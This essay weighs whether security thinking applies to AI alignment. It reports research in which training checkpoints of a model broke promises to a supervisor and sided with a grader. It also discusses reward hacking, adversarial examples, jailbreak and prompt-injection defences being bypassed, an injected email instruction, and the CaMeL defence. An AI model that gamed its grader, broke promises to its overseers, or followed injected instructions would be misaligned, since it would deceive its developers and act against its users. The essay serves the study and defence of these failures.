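In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argued that security is the wrong field to learn from. Most human work isn't like computer security, and Pope saw no reason to expect that machine learning would be. In the discussion that followed, Pope added that the laws that govern training are not an adversary. A misaligned AI would be an adversary, and a security mindset would then be appropriate, but researchers are trying to avoid creating one.

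Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though he calls this a large "if". The disagreement is therefore about how much pressure a design faces before anyone has built a hostile system.

Critics also say that neural networks tolerate changes that would break other machines. *IABIED Book Review* gives three examples. Engineers can often swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also add or remove an ability by adding numbers to the model's internal values. Models often become more robust as they get larger, whereas a larger program usually has more places to fail.

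These observations are a good reason not to treat a neural network like a C program, in which one wrong byte can be fatal. But they mostly concern changes that weren't chosen to cause harm, while Yudkowsky's first premise is about inputs that somebody or something has searched for. A system can tolerate random damage well and still be fragile against chosen inputs.

A more practical objection is that most insecure software works well enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy. The reader pointed out that banks treat fraud as a modest yearly cost and reimburse customers, and asked whether this was really a mistake. The dialogue itself accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for software that can't destroy anything important.

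The objection holds for AI systems whose mistakes are limited and reversible. A company can correct a chatbot that gives mistaken refunds, just as a bank can repay stolen money. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* replies that AI may be different because making it more useful can also make it a powerful adversary. That reply depends on the third premise, so anyone who doubts that AI failures will be irreversible has little reason to accept it.

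*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is untestable because it relies on parables and analogies about systems that don't exist. The paper considers the most plausible risks to be those with precedents in existing models, such as flattering users and reward hacking, which researchers can at least measure.

### Pressure without an attacker

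Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which may be a set of software tests or another AI model, can have flaws.

Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and gets full marks without doing the task. A tester who reads a few thousand answers probably won't see one. A training run that generates 10 million answers will produce about ten and reward them. If each round of training then raises the odds of such an answer by half, they will make up about half of all answers after 34 rounds. Training can therefore find a flaw in the grader and make exploiting it common without any attacker. A fuzzer works in a similar way when it keeps the inputs that reach new code.

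According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, a system is most likely to exploit another model that helps to train or check it when the helper's output is what training tries to improve. The risk is lower when the training goal is largely independent of the helper, as with a tool that only inspects the finished model. The article adds that the "adversary" might be a relatively stupid optimization process, such as the routine that adjusts the weights. This supports Pope's view that training isn't a scheming opponent, but also shows why a developer may still need to defend against it.

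*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training had taught a model to seek its grader's approval. This is normally hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took checkpoints, versions saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint further on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete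 only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before seeing any documents as after seeing ones that described a grader that rewarded completion. So it hadn't learned to break promises from the documents, and it mostly stopped when it believed the grader would object.

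Across 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also found that the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied by task. They found that a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

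These results show that ordinary training for ability can create the kind of pressure Yudkowsky described, with no attacker involved. More varied training may not remove this pressure, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI also gave that model safety training.

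### Adversarial examples since 2013

The closest thing to a long record of attacks on neural networks comes from image recognition. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation. Imagine a model that multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains *n* = 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size *m*, and every number in the picture changes by a tiny amount ε, the score changes as follows:

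random directions: typically ε × m × √n

directions chosen by an attacker: ε × m × n

The attacker's changes all push the score the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out. The attacker's changes therefore move the score √n, or about 388, times as far, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. Real networks are more complicated, but over small distances many behave enough like this for the attack to work. A network can therefore give the right answer despite visible random noise and still fail on a change nobody can see.

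Researchers proposed many defences, and most worked against the attacks their inventors tried. Other researchers then designed adaptive attacks, which target a specific defence. Nicholas Carlini, who later used Claude Code to search the Linux kernel, took part in all four of the reviews below.

| Year | Published defences examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 ways to detect altered images | All bypassed |
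| 2018 | 9 defences accepted by one conference | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| 2020 | 13 defences | All broken or greatly weakened |
| 2025 | 12 defences for language models | Most bypassed in over 90% of cases |

The last of these, from October 2025, covered defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its own rules, and against prompt injection. The inventors of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The reviewers tested the defences with automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants, and the participants got past every defence they faced.

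In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers that their field might look like his in ten years if it followed the same path.

The best image defence, adversarial training, adds attacked pictures to the training data. On a standard set of small pictures, in which the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached about 46 percent accuracy under attack in 2017. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent in 2024, and estimated that accuracy would level off near 90 percent as models and data grew. The same kinds of network identify well over 90 percent of unaltered pictures. This is real progress on a narrow problem, but the 2024 network still misidentifies about a quarter of attacked pictures.

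Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar with text. As Daniel Ziegler explains in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the team wanted a story-writing system that would never describe an injury, whatever prompt it received. Injuries stood in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI. The team trained a classifier to reject violent continuations, and added the examples that got past it to its training data. People using a special search tool then needed 26 minutes to find another failure, up from 13. That improvement is useful, but it resembles a mitigation much more than the elimination of a class of failure.

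Greater ability doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developers and others trained versions to resist the attack, but in 2024 researchers found new attacks that beat every defence they tested. This weakens the hope that models will become robust just by getting larger and more skilled.

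All these studies are limited as evidence about alignment, because a model that misreads a photograph has made an error of perception and may still be trying to do what its user wants. The studies show how hard it is to make a trained network behave correctly on every input, but they provide less evidence about how likely a network is to acquire a harmful goal.

### Prompt injection has no placeholder

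Prompt injection is closer to alignment, because it makes an AI system act for the wrong person. Suppose an assistant with access to someone's email reads a message containing the sentence "Forward the latest invoice to this address." The assistant should treat the sentence as part of the message, but may follow it as an instruction. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection.

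Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, because the database determines what the query will do before it receives a visitor's data. A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the pieces of text it processes. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will.

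In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that this difference could make prompt injection worse than SQL injection. It said developers might never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and advised them to limit the harm a successful attack can do. It suggested that a language model might be the wrong tool where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

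Training can still make attacks much rarer. The trouble is that an attacker can often try again. If a model resists 99.9 percent of attempts and an attacker makes 1,000 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A placeholder in a database query has no failure rate of this kind, however often someone tries.

### CaMeL: separating commands from data

Developers can get some of that certainty back by building it into the software around the model. In March 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich described one such system, CaMeL. One of the colleagues was Christoph Kern, whose safe libraries had nearly removed SQL injection from Google's code.

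Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request with two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, and sends the document.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two items. It has no access to any tools, so it can't send anything even if the notes contain hidden instructions.
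3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the document, it checks a written policy, such as a rule that only people who already have access to a document may receive it.

An attacker who has edited the notes might still change the address that the second model extracts. But the interpreter would then detect that the recipient has no right to the document, and would stop or ask the user. Like Google's compiler checks, this protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

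In a standard test of AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as many tokens. Software companies turned down memory protections with much less overhead, so many would probably consider this a lot of overhead for everyday use. They might accept it for an assistant that can make payments.

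CaMeL also can't handle tasks where the plan depends on a stranger's text, such as when a user asks the assistant to "do whatever the email says". Someone has to write the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving them without reading. An attacker can also put false statements into a document that the second model summarises, and the policies won't prevent a misleading summary because producing one involves no forbidden action.

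For alignment, the larger gap is that CaMeL assumes the planning model is trustworthy. It prevents outsiders from taking over the plan, but a planning model with aims of its own could write a harmful plan that the policies allow. The policies still limit the damage, as seL4 can contain a faulty program, but they don't align the model's aims with its user's.

### What a proof about an AI system would need

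A memory-safe language makes a whole kind of mistake impossible to write. Nobody has an equivalent for harmful intentions in AI, partly because nobody can tell where in a model's weights they would be. Some researchers have therefore proposed proving properties of an AI system's behavior.

This already works for narrow properties of neural networks. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used a method called randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many noisy copies of a picture and the most common answer is used. This gives a statistical guarantee, with a very small chance of error, that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. On a standard collection of photographs, the network gave the right answer with such a guarantee for 49 percent of the pictures. The guarantee covered only tiny alterations. The largest, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, would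 change each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

Even if the figure were 100 percent, the guarantee would cover only small changes to individual pixel values. An attacker could still rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. The specification is easy to write because it leaves out most of what people mean by "looks the same".

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a much more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks proofs. Before acting, the AI would have to supply a proof that its actions satisfy the specification in every situation the world model allows. People would not need to understand the AI, since the verifier could check its proof,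 much as Rocq checked Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries.

Formal verification appeals to people worried about very capable AI systems. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites Christine Peterson and colleagues' point that the security of a formally verified system doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. An attacker can't make a false theorem true, however intelligent they are. But they can exploit behavior the theorem doesn't cover, as researchers did with Rowhammer and Spectre, and a more capable attacker would presumably be better at this.

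The approach is most promising where engineers can state the danger precisely. For an electricity grid, they might require that no line carries more current than its limit. The world model would be a model of the grid, which engineers already have. In 2024 Britain's research agency ARIA began funding work on the approach for uses such as power grids.

"Do not harm anyone" is far harder to specify. A proof would need a definition of harm that covers disputed cases, such as a medicine with side effects or an argument that changes someone's vote, and a world model that predicts how people will react. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that researchers can't expect strong guarantees about such outcomes in the physical world, because they lack the accurate models and measurements the proofs would require.

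Even simple rules can leave out something important. Lecture notes for another MIT security course describe airlines that let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time. Some systems allowed changes even after boarding, so a passenger could use the same ticket for one flight after another. The software correctly enforced a flawed policy. An AI system rewarded for finding profitable actions would be well placed to find such gaps.

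More capable AI could help write better specifications, and people could test them by searching for loopholes, as Böhme recommends for verified software. This would reduce the problem but not solve it, because somebody would still have to decide whether each loophole allows something people didn't want.

### How many years of research

Buffer overflows have lasted 54 years, but that mostly reflects how long companies took to adopt a remedy they could afford, and research was only one part of the delay. SQL injection, for instance, is still common although its remedy is older than the first published attack. The age of these vulnerabilities therefore doesn't imply that alignment will take at least as long.

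Old code and poor incentives explain much of that delay, and both apply differently to AI. A few companies make the leading models and replace them within months, so a practical fix could reach most users much faster than Rust is reaching the Linux kernel, though models that people had already downloaded would remain unfixed. Having few suppliers doesn't ensure a quick fix, as memory makers' slow response to Rowhammer showed, and AI companies would have similar reasons to avoid a fix that made their products slower or less useful.

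Adversarial examples are a better guide to how hard the research itself is, because the main obstacle is the lack of a complete remedy, not developers' reluctance to adopt one. After 13 years, developers have better defences but still can't eliminate adversarial examples. This is evidence against expecting a quick and complete solution to robustness, but it doesn't show how long a solution will take. It also doesn't show whether alignment requires one, because a system with limited powers may be safe enough even if some inputs make it fail.

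In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, a security expert estimates that a robust version of a new and complicated system takes at least 50 percent or two years longer to develop than a careless one, whichever is less. The expert calls this a very optimistic minimum and gives no data for it. The estimate is also for projects whose engineers know what they are trying to build, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about what a finished solution would be.

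How long past work took is an especially poor guide now that AI does part of the work. AI has already made software proofs much less laborious, and it could speed up alignment research in the same way where a machine can check the answer. But researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker for judging whether a model's good behaviour reflects its aims or its beliefs about the grader. Faster models may give them more results to judge without making the judgments easier.
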